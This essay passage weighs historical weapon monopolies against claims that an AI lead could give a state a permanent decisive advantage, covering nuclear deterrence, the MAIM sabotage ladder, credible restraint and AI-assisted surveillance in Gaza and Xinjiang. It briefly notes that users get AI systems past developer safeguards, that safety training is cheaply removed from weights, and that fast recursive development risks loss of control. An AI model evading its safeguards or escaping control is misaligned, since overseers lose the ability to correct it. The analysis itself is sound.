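The American atomic monopoly probably did restrain the Soviet Union. Soviet forces did not attack the Berlin airlift or prepare for a wider war, and between 1945 and 1947 the Soviet Union had backed down over Iran, Turkey and its demand for a share in occupying Japan. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to fear of the bomb, but notes that there is little direct evidence about Soviet thinking during the blockade. The Soviet Union also had reason to avoid a war because it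 had just lost some 27 million people.

Holloway thinks the bomb also made Stalin harder to bargain with. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. He adopted what he called a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness", fearing that any concession would invite more pressure.

The United States tried to keep the Soviet Union from getting a bomb by buying up the world's rich uranium ore with Britain and restricting exports of equipment. The Soviet Union made do with ore that was often only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) describes how much American analysts trusted these controls. In early 1947 they learned that a factory in eastern Germany was making 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which chemists use to extract uranium metal. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The analysts discounted the report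 because it did not fit their estimates of Soviet ore. On 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

Burr (2009) estimates that spies shortened the Soviet bomb project by a year or two, so without them the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years. The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union still had only a handful of usable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953.

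### Why the monopoly did not bring control

Up to 1948, the shortage of bombs and the strength of the Soviet army are enough to explain why the United States did not force its terms on Stalin. A preventive war would have done great damage, because the Soviet Union could already have taken western Europe, the main thing the United States wanted to protect. American leaders also thought the Soviet Union would not have a bomb until about 1953, so waiting seemed safer than it was. In his letter, Russell repeated the advice of professional strategists to wait a few years, because they expected that the West would be stronger by then and Russia would still have no bomb.

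Restraint mattered more afterwards. In 1951 the United States had 438 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had only a handful, but the United States still did not attack. Truman did not want to use the bomb again, and his officials found few good targets for it in Korea and strong opposition among American allies. Restraint was not the only reason, because Soviet divisions could still reach the English Channel.

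Even with a much larger arsenal, the United States would have faced the problem of ruling the Soviet Union after a war. American plans assumed that an army would have to threaten the country on the ground or occupy key points.

### Precision weapons and drones

In the war over Kuwait in 1991, American aircraft hit bridges and bunkers with guided bombs, and stealth aircraft flew over Baghdad almost at will. Only the United States and a few allies could do anything similar. In 2014 the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, began a search for new technologies because, in Brow's account, rivals' missiles and air defences had largely removed the American advantage.

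Weapons guidance became cheap because civilian industry produced much of what it needed, from satellite navigation to small cameras and processors. In July 2006 Hezbollah hit an Israeli warship with a guided missile. In September 2019 drones and cruise missiles struck two Saudi oil plants and briefly halved the country's oil output. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied responsibility.

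A few months before that attack, Mauro Gilli said in the interview with Gady that the debate on drone warfare had almost faded away. He argued that drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures, hard to make reliable and dependent on communications that most countries lacked. The next year Azerbaijan won a war using drones, and since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have used them in enormous numbers.

His technical points were still partly right. Jamming stops many drones in Ukraine, and Ukrainian units rely heavily on an American company's satellites. But the drones' low cost makes up for the losses. If a drone costs $500 and four out of five fail, each hit costs $2,500, and the target may be a tank worth several million.

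The United States has kept its lead in other respects. Brow found that stealth gave a longer advantage than radar or the atomic bomb, though the United States used stealth mainly against much weaker enemies. Iran could not keep American and Israeli aircraft out of its skies in 2025 or 2026, but it could endanger shipping with cheap drones. The ability to find and strike hundreds of targets across a defended country has spread much less than the ability to hit a ship or a refinery, which spread quickly.

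### Lead times compared

| Lead | From | To | What counts as catching up | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | A comparable ship in service | 3 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | A test of a full-scale design | 3 |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | A first test | 4 |
| Atomic arsenal | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1953 | Production in quantity | 8 |
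| Precision strike, great powers | United States, 1991 | China and Russia, 2014 | Missiles and air defences that offset the American edge | 23 |
| Precision strike, regional powers | United States, 1991 | Iran, 2019 | Accurate long-range attack on a major site | 28 |
| Breech-loading rifles | Britain, 1868 | Ethiopia, 1896 | Victory over a European army in open battle | 28 |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | A stealth fighter in service | 34 |
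| Steam warships | United States, 1853 | Japan, 1905 | Victory over a European fleet | 52 |

The length of each lead in the last column depends heavily on the definition of catching up in the column before it. The atomic lead lasted either four or eight years, depending on the definition, and the stealth lead would be even longer if catching up meant equal performance. Even so, industrial rivals that made one weapon a national priority matched it within a few years, while countries that had to import weapons or build new institutions took a generation or more.

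Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* uses nuclear weapons as an example of a powerful technology that has not spread widely. Only nine states have them after 81 years, though many more could have built them. This offers a victor limited reassurance, because many of the states that abstained had American protection, and the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, was the first to follow it in building them.

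Organski and Kugler estimate that a defeated industrial state takes 15 to 20 years to recover economically, far longer than the shortest leads in the table. A victor would therefore have to keep producing new advantages to stay ahead until the loser recovered. But none of the rivals that caught up within a decade had just lost a war to the leader. A disarmed country under inspection would probably need more time, as Germany did after 1919.

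## Whether an AI lead over rival states could be decisive and permanent

Some writers think advanced AI could keep giving its owner new advantages by inventing weapons and designing better AI. The first state to build such a system might then turn a lead of a few months into a permanent decisive strategic advantage (DSA). No state has yet had such a lead, so both sides of the debate rely heavily on extrapolation.

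### How a small lead could become a large one

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expected companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by about 2027. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an outline on the EA Forum, he meant AI that could do any job a person can do remotely. Copies of it would then do AI research and within about a year produce superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence would settle the contest between the United States and China.

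In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how AI could speed up AI research. If one AI did world-class research at 100 times a person's pace, 10,000 copies would on paper equal a million researchers. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think the first state to do this might stay ahead for years or indefinitely, but that anyone who tried it at full speed would probably lose control of the AI.

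AI already does much of the routine work of building AI. By January 2026 it was doing 90 per cent of the programming behind Anthropic's products, including its own AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But research also involves deciding what to test, and experiments take time and computing power however fast the researchers think.

Aschenbrenner's military argument depends on a short lead being enough. In passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he says AI could go from roughly human level to well beyond it in a few months. Better sensors and targeting would improve missile defence, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He concludes that the advantage would hold even against a nuclear power. Once its victory was clear, the United States would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits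 of AI if China accepted limits on the technology. Moderate terms like these can keep a peace, but China would have no way to enforce them.

Dario Amodei expressed a similar hope in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), writing that democracies might turn superiority in AI into a lasting advantage and that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. The physicist Max Tegmark reports that Amodei and the research organisation RAND call the strategy an "entente". An eternal 1991 would require a more durable lead than the one the United States had over China and Russia in precision weapons, which lasted only until about 2014.

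Amodei is more worried in his 2026 essays. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he doubted whether political and social systems were mature enough for "almost unimaginable power". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found this entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. *Policy on the AI Exponential* criticizes governments for moving far more slowly than AI. The clearest change came in November, when Amodei proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that governments should be able to block risky training, and that developers should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. A country could accept the 60-to-90-day delay and stay ahead, but Amodei now wants to slow the process that was supposed to make a lead permanent.

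### What a lag of a few months amounts to

If AI capability grows by a factor G each year, and a follower is t years behind on the same path, the leader's capability is G^t times the follower's. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, needing a sixth of the computing to get the same result. The table shows the leader's advantage for different lags at that rate and at two faster ones.

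| Growth in a year | Three months behind | Six months behind | One year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 100 times | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 times | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

Hundredfold growth per year would require progress about 2.6 times as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate. If progress became ten times as fast, as in the example from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a six-month lag would amount to a nearly 8,000-fold gap. Nobody knows whether progress could continue at that speed for long, since even a perfect researcher needs chips, electricity and workable ideas after the easy ones have run out.

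At today's pace, a short lead in algorithms gives a modest advantage. If a leader's algorithms are 2.4 times as efficient, a rival can match it by using 2.4 times as many chips. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing as China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025), an article by a law professor at Peking University. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, a tenfold advantage in computing is worth about fifteen months of better algorithms. The American advantage may therefore rest more on chips than on being a few months ahead in research. A 90-day wait like the one Amodei proposes would give up a factor of about 1.6 in efficiency if China did not wait too.

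Fast progress alone does not make a lead permanent. If both sides improve at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same, and if progress slows, the ratio shrinks even though the follower is still the same number of months behind. Suppose growth jumps from sixfold to a hundredfold a year, returns to normal after one year, and the follower goes through the same year of rapid growth six months after the leader. The leader's advantage rises from 2.4 times to 10 times over six months, stays there for six more, and falls back to 2.4 times over the next six. To keep its unusually strong position, the leader would have to use those eighteen months to stop the follower, which is why Govind Pimpale's definition of a decisive strategic advantage depends on whether an actor could and would hold everyone else back.

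Believers in a permanent lead reply that if better AI always does faster research, the leader will always grow faster than the follower, and the gap will widen even if neither side attacks the other. This holds only as long as each improvement makes the next one easier. If improvements become harder to find, the leader runs into that difficulty first, and the follower gains ground.

### How quickly rivals catch up

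So far, Chinese AI models have stayed close behind American ones. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, cited by Abiri. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a set of competition mathematics problems.

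Those figures are now old, and differences in scores are a poor measure of a lead. When the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, a follower can close the gap in scores without closing the gap in ability. A lag in time is easier to interpret. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the best closed models, which are American, by some months. If the lag is three to nine months, a sixfold yearly gain puts the leaders ahead by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.8. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap may be larger.

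Catching up in AI costs less than leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that a developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million on computing to train a model comparable to an American one that had cost roughly $100 million, although Abiri adds that DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher. Researchers also change jobs and publish their methods, and a company that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot take them back.

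Rivals may also steal a leading model's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, on which only the highest can withstand a state that makes the theft a top priority. They place AI companies at level two or three and doubt that any quick fix could raise them to four or five within months. The weights contain most of what training produced, whereas much of the knowledge needed to build a jet engine is in engineers' heads. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it. Making advanced chips seems to depend much more on knowledge in engineers' heads, as making jet engines does.

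Some predictions of an unbeatable lead can already be checked. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are still close competitors, and Chinese developers remain in contention. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a personal blog, judges that Aschenbrenner predicted trends in computing and energy better than he predicted government actions.

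This record weakens the case for a permanent lead without refuting it. Abiri concludes that advantages in AI last for months, not decades, but his evidence comes from years when people did nearly all the research. If AI takes over most of that work, and the leader keeps its best systems secret, distillation and the movement of staff would help followers less, and theft would matter more.

### Whether better AI wins wars

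Even a lasting gap would not be decisive if slightly weaker AI were good enough for defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progressing through numbered levels, where level 30 might dominate level 15 but not level 29. In that case, a rival a few months behind would be safe, but one that had dropped out of the competition would not. Advocates of racing seem to assume instead that at some level, AI dominates anything weaker, including the level just below.

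The argument could go either way in computer security. A country whose AI is a few months behind its rival's could still find and repair most of the flaws in its own software before the rival used them. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this would protect power grids and water systems, which often run old software that their operators cannot easily update. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has not repaired. If they are right, even a small lead might allow great damage, but a state that can damage a country's power supply cannot necessarily dictate to its government.

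Other forms of military power take longer to change. Ding and Dafoe (2023), whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought progress in AI was unlikely to produce military dominance quickly. An AI might design an excellent drone in an afternoon, but an army still needs factories to build a million of them. Michael Horowitz, whose theory of diffusion stresses how slowly armies reorganise, suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that leadership in a technology is less than half of what turns it into military power. Aschenbrenner would reply that robots could build the factories, which would shorten the delay a good deal if it happened. The side that started with more factories would then have an advantage, and that is not necessarily the side with the better AI.

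Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in any conventional contest but could not stop them from using nuclear weapons. Much better drones or a cyberweapon that shut down a whole country's infrastructure might be enough to achieve this. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons. Subnuclear dominance would give the leader roughly the advantage over most countries that the United States had over Iraq in 1991, but only a strategic monopoly would let it dictate terms to China or Russia.

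### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. China and Russia protect theirs by putting missiles on trucks that keep moving and on submarines that are hard to find. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might locate all the trucks, track the submarines, or run a missile defence that stopped any missiles left after a first strike.

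Horowitz explains why destroying a rival's launchers and tracking its submarines would be hard. After locating a launcher, the attacker has to send its position to a weapon, and the launcher may move before the weapon arrives. The attacker would have to do this for every launcher in a large country at almost the same moment, while the defender was hiding them. Underwater drones are small, so they carry little power, and they cannot easily communicate through water. Even watching the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines have to use would take a vast number of sensors, and better sensors would depend on batteries and electronics as well as AI.

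The attacker also needs near-perfect results. If a country has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 0.99 probability of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a probability of about 0.9995 for each launcher.

Missile defence improves the attacker's odds. If each launcher that survives fires one warhead, and the defence stops nine warheads in ten, then each launcher has one chance in a thousand of landing a warhead on the attacker. The chance that none gets through rises to about 90 per cent. A leading state with those odds might be tempted to threaten an attack, though attacking would still carry about a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. The calculation also assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the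 others'. A cyberattack on the defender's command system could disable all of them at once, and this may be a more plausible route to a first strike than finding every launcher. But the attacker could not test it beforehand, and the defender could give local commanders authority to fire.

Horowitz discusses AI that does particular jobs, not AGI, and he concedes that the danger would be greater if AI, batteries, communications and weapons all improved faster than most experts expect. He illustrates how uncertain such forecasts are with a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected AI to take about 45 years to do mathematical research; it took less than ten. Advocates of a decisive lead assume that the AI would also invent the better batteries and sensors, so Horowitz's obstacles show how much it would have to invent, but they don't show that it couldn't.

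A rival that feared losing its missiles could build more of them, prepare to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack, or develop other weapons, such as the nuclear-armed underwater drone Russia has been working on. Horowitz expects states to accept more dangerous uses of AI when they are less confident in their second strike. These measures would make domination harder and accidental war more likely. Even a false belief that the leader could disarm its rivals could prompt them, because a rival has to decide before it can be sure.

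### Resistance before the advantage exists

The losers in earlier wars resisted after they were beaten, but a state that expects AI to make its rival unbeatable has a reason to resist beforehand, because it will never have a better chance. Like a victor watching a defeated enemy recover, it would rather fight than face a large and rapid shift in power.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to turn this motive into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to wreck the project. They describe a ladder of increasingly serious steps:

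| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages |
| Covert sabotage | Making chips fail more often, or quietly spoiling a training run |
| Open cyberattack | Shutting down a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at the data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

They think this situation already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. They therefore want states to leave their data centres exposed, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They also want governments to build the centres far from cities, say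 clearly what would provoke an attack, and let others inspect their projects.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that sabotage could delay AI projects but doubt that it could do more. Algorithms and chips would keep improving while the large projects were stalled, and developers may learn to spread training over many small sites, which would leave attackers without a target. AI may also help companies find spies and repair their software. Missiles would then be the only effective threat, and a state could easily fire them at the wrong building. Deterrence also works only if every government knows the rules beforehand. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear line, the use of a weapon, but a line is harder to draw for AI because several companies train better models all the time.

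The historical record suggests that states use preventive force mainly against opponents who cannot hit back hard. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but China tested its first bomb in 1964 undisturbed. Israel and the United States did bomb Iran's programme, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. China or Russia might attack an American data centre if its leaders believed their survival was at stake, but they would be attacking a country that could destroy them. Covert sabotage is much more likely, and could delay a project without either side admitting to it. Patell and Guest report that scholars differ greatly over how likely preventive war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider it most likely.

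Fear of a rival's lead may also speed up the race that produces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show this with a table of payoffs, where the numbers only rank the outcomes. In the version where racing might not yield a decisive strategic advantage, two countries that both hold back get 3 each. If both race, they get 1 each, because racing raises the risk of disaster. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the best choice in every case. But with these payoffs racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race.

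Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore depends on two further claims, that cooperation brings benefits of its own and that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. Suppose a country's rival races with probability p if the country races and r if the country holds back. Treating the payoffs as real quantities and leaving out any extra benefits of cooperation, racing is worth 3 − 2p and holding back is worth 3 − 3r, so holding back is better when r is less than two-thirds of p. If the rival has a 90 per cent chance of racing when the country races, that chance would have to fall below 60 per cent when the country holds back. Whether American restraint would influence China that much is an open question. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research that found little evidence in 2025 that China was racing to AGI, which would make restraint more promising.

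### Whether the leader could promise restraint

A leader might avoid preventive attack by convincing its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to destroy them as independent states, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". This is an extreme form of the commitment problem, because nobody could punish the leader for breaking its promise once it had the advantage.

Rivals could stay at peace, however, without being certain that the United States would keep a promise not to abuse a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Suppose a government would rather start a war than accept more than a 10 per cent chance of the United States gaining a DSA and abusing it. If it were sure that the United States would get one, it would have to put the chance of abuse at 10 per cent at most. But if it thinks there is an even chance that a DSA is possible, and an even chance that the United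 States would get it if so, it can accept a chance of abuse of up to 40 per cent. Patell and Guest add that rivals may expect to catch up, in which case the promise has to last only until they do.

Two problems undermine most ways of making the promise believable. First, AI would change the stakes, so a penalty that looks crushing today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, intentions change. A president who sincerely promises restraint will leave office, and even the same president may want different things once domination becomes possible.

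Public promises normally gain credibility because breaking them damages a reputation, but this works poorly for a promise not to dominate rivals. American voters may not want to punish a leader for deceiving an adversary, and other governments can retaliate only if they still have the power to do so. Spending heavily to show good faith does not work either. A state that secretly intends to dominate its rivals gains even more than a peaceful state from avoiding a preventive war, so it would pay at least as much to reassure them. Rivals therefore could not tell from the spending which kind of state they faced.

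Patell and Guest think a deposit is more promising. The United States could place valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its word. The deposit would have to be very large and grow with the economy. A deposit worth 5 per cent of national output would fall to half a per cent if AI made the economy ten times bigger. It would also have to stay in place, since a patient aggressor could otherwise wait to get it back before attacking. They suggest housing many of America's AI chips in a country it does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States attacked. To keep the chips, the United States would have to seize them and defeat its rival at the same time. Patell and Guest acknowledge that no American government would agree to this now. The host would also need to be neutral and brave enough to destroy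 the chips.

The United States could also try to make itself unable to violate other countries' sovereignty, by building weapons that fire only in response to an attack or by training its AI systems to refuse to help with such violations. Neither method is reliable yet. Users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove such training. An AI that never helped with weapons might still make scientific discoveries that others turned into weapons. Most importantly, rivals would need proof that the United States had no secret system without these limits. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments could not agree on how to inspect atomic plants, which were large and few. A hidden data centre would also be large, but a copy of a model would be harder to find because it fits on a few disks.

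Ordinary politics could provide part of the reassurance. Congress could require a vote before any first strike, and the government could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. The wording of such laws would matter, because an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Patell and Guest point out that one proposed reform of Congress's war powers covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

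They expect no single measure to be enough, but think several together might reduce a rival's fear enough to keep it from attacking. This seems plausible while the rival doubts that a DSA is possible, and much less so if one appears to be months away. Governments would therefore do best to arrange the deposits and inspections before anyone needs them, but that is also when they have the least reason to accept them. Promises would be more believable if the lead were likely to be short, because other countries would then regain the power to punish a leading state that had broken them.

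## Whether AI could prevent resistance by a defeated population

A state that used a lead in AI to defeat a rival would still have to deal with the rival's people. Earlier victors with far better weapons often struggled with this. AI might weaken each of the main sources of resistance, if the victor could meet some demanding conditions.

| Source of resistance | What AI might do | What that would require |
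|---|---|---|
| Neighbours hide insurgents | Find them through cameras, phones and messages | Data on nearly everyone, and few errors |
| Soldiers' deaths wear down support at home | Replace soldiers with machines | Reliable robots that can do a patrol's work |
| The ruler needs local labour | Automate mines, farms and factories | Production that saboteurs cannot easily stop |
| People want the ruler gone | Provide for them generously, or persuade them | Willingness to share, and some trust |

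### Surveillance in place of informants

An army cannot arrest insurgents it cannot identify. Facial recognition can track a suspect without help from neighbours, who may be too frightened to talk. Language models could similarly help identify insurgents from their messages. According to the case study *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), state surveillance systems already use several abilities that chatbots now offer to anyone, such as classifying texts and mapping social networks. Intelligence agencies have long collected more messages than their staff could read, and a language model could read them all.

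Even accurate software makes many mistakes when used to find something rare. Suppose a ruler screens a million people, 10,000 of them insurgents, with software that flags 90 per cent of insurgents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 9,000 insurgents and 9,900 innocent people. If arrests reduce the insurgents to 100, the same software flags 90 of them and about 10,000 innocent people. A second check can remove many of these errors, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A man who shares a house and a phone with an insurgent will probably be flagged by both checks.

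### Gaza before and after October 2023

Israel watched Gaza about as closely as any state has watched a territory without stationing troops there. It controlled the airspace and the population registry, intercepted calls and flew drones overhead. In 2021 it finished a barrier with cameras, radar, underground sensors and remote-controlled machine guns, costing about $1.1 billion. On 7 October 2023, small drones dropped explosives on the cameras and guns, and Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, broke through the barrier in dozens of places with allied groups. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

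Israel had much of the information it needed. Its intelligence services had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier, and lookouts and a junior analyst had warned of rehearsals. Senior officers discounted the warnings because they thought Hamas neither could nor wanted to carry out the plan. Better software might have given the warnings more weight, but it would have had few examples to learn from. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made a similar point about nuclear warning systems in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said that nobody knows what data would teach an AI to recognise a surprise attack, and that AI systems often do badly in situations unlike their training data.

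In the war that followed, the Israeli army used AI to help choose targets. The magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Gazans as suspected militants. It said officers had found the system right about 90 per cent of the time in a sample, and often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. At that rate, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. The army replied that it did not use AI to identify militants, and that the system only helped analysts cross-check intelligence. By the end of 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead.

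Israel killed most of Hamas's senior leaders, but the organisation survived. The Yeshiva World's *SECURITY ESTIMATE*, relaying an Israeli broadcaster, put Hamas's armed wing at 25,000 members in July 2026, down from 35,000 before the war. Israel says it killed around 20,000 fighters from Hamas and allied groups, so Hamas has probably recruited thousands of replacements.

The ceasefire of October 2025 ended the major fighting but left Gaza divided. In July 2026, Hamas agreed to hand its weapons to a Palestinian governing committee while Israel withdrew in stages, according to Al-Monitor's *Hamas agrees to disarm under Trump plan, but no word from Israel* (2026). Hamas repeated that commitment on 30 November, according to *Hamas Says It's Committed to US-Backed Disarmament Proposal* (DeCamp, 2026), published by the advocacy site Antiwar.com. But under the plan, disarmament begins only after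 a two-week ceasefire. Israel had refused one and was still carrying out daily strikes, according to *Under pressure from U.S., Israel approves Gaza peace force deployment* (Ravid, 2026). Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu doubted that Hamas would ever disarm and said the group was rearming.

On 29 November, Israel's cabinet approved a small international force for Gaza. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israel approves initial deployment of Gaza stabilization force* reported that hundreds of Moroccan and Ugandan soldiers were expected along the Yellow Line, which separates the areas that Israel and Hamas control. The approval gave the force a narrower task than the UN Security Council had authorised a year earlier, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel approves limited International Stabilization Force mission to enter Gaza* (2026).

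Hamas was meanwhile governing again. According to Israeli data in Israel National News' *80,000 operatives* (2026), its ministries and 22 municipalities had resumed work, and it was taxing merchants and recruiting young people. The 80,000 operatives in the title must include many civil officials, since the armed wing is much smaller. In October, Israeli officials said that Hamas could raid army posts or abduct soldiers but could not repeat the 2023 attack on the same scale (Eichner and Ben Kimon, *What's behind Hamas's threat, and can it strike Israel?*, 2026). These figures and judgements come from Israeli sources, which have reasons to stress the threat.

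Hamas recovered more because nobody replaced it as Gaza's government than because Israel lacked information. In March 2024 the Israeli defence minister, Yoav Gallant, told the cabinet that Hamas would not fall unless somebody else took over Gaza's administration. *Hamas survived Israel’s military assault* (Crissy and Halabi, 2026) reports that ministers rejected the options he offered and agreed on no other. AI helped Israel find people to kill, but Gazans still needed someone to run the hospitals and settle disputes.

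Gaza is a poor test of how well AI could control a population under full occupation, because Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers in 2005 and Hamas could build tunnels out of view of cameras.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best statistical evidence on AI and unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts between Chinese security agencies and facial-recognition companies, and found that local police bought more facial-recognition technology in the three months after unrest.

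That finding made it harder to tell whether the technology worked. If police buy AI where people protest, places with more AI will tend to have more protests, even if the AI prevents some of them. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, because conditions such as thunder and poor visibility affect whether people join in when unrest breaks out elsewhere in China. They estimated how much weather that favoured unrest increased it in each prefecture, a subdivision of a province. They then checked whether the increase was smaller where police had already bought more AI.

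In prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more AI than average, a substantial difference, the effect of weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. An equivalent increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools did not clearly reduce unrest, so the results probably do not just reflect richer or better-run local governments. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

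The study provides good evidence about the unrest it measured, but that unrest differs considerably from resistance to conquest. Only about a quarter of the recorded episodes were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. Someone who demands unpaid wages takes a much smaller risk than an insurgent. The weather was close to random, but the police chose how much AI to buy. Two of the four estimates for AI without cameras were significant only at the 10 per cent level. Beraja and colleagues caution that their findings do not mean that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their data end in 2020, before language models were widely available. The 2026 case study of ChatGPT examines what those models can do for surveillance, not whether they reduce unrest.

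### Xinjiang

China's campaign in Xinjiang, in its far north-west, is a harsher example. About 12 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, live there. In 2013 and 2014, attackers whom the government identified as Uyghur militants killed dozens of civilians, including 31 at a railway station in the southern city of Kunming. From 2016 the authorities built thousands of small police stations and collected residents' fingerprints, DNA and face scans. They also fed records from checkpoints, phones and home visits into a single police system that selected people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app that supplied data to this system and found that it treated using too much electricity or avoiding the front door as suspicious.

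Leaked documents show that in one week of June 2017 the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the government called training centres and detained 706 more on criminal charges. Researchers estimate that the centres held a million people or more at their peak. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, which China denies.

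The Chinese government said in March 2019 that Xinjiang had seen no terrorist attack for more than two years, and no large attack has come to light since. Outsiders cannot easily check the government's claim because the authorities restrict reporters and researchers, but a major attack would be hard to hide completely.

The system did not have to be accurate, because the authorities were willing to detain huge numbers of people who had done nothing violent. Wrongful arrests usually create new insurgents, but the detainees could not join an insurgency, and their relatives knew they could be detained too.

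Surveillance in Xinjiang still relied on many people. The region advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year after August 2016, and the government sent more than a million officials to stay with Uyghur and other Muslim families. The cameras and software probably helped officials decide whom to detain, but nobody can separate the technology's effect from that of the police, the camps and the home visits.

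Other circumstances also favoured the government. Uyghurs are less than 1 per cent of China's population, Han Chinese make up about two-fifths of Xinjiang's, and no foreign state armed a rebellion. Open resistance stopped even though none of Edelstein's conditions for a successful occupation applied. Xinjiang is therefore strong evidence that a ruler can suppress violence without the population's consent, but much weaker evidence about a newly conquered country whose people outnumber the conquerors.

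### Machines in place of garrisons

Replacing soldiers with robots would take away one of the insurgents' most effective tactics, inflicting casualties. Mack argued that weak peoples win long wars because casualties and setbacks divide the stronger side, and few voters would grieve over lost robots. The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* adds that robots may follow orders that human soldiers would refuse. Empires often recruited police from another ethnic group so that they would feel less sympathy for the people they controlled. The post suggests that autonomous weapons could have the same effect on a much larger scale and would be harder to bribe.

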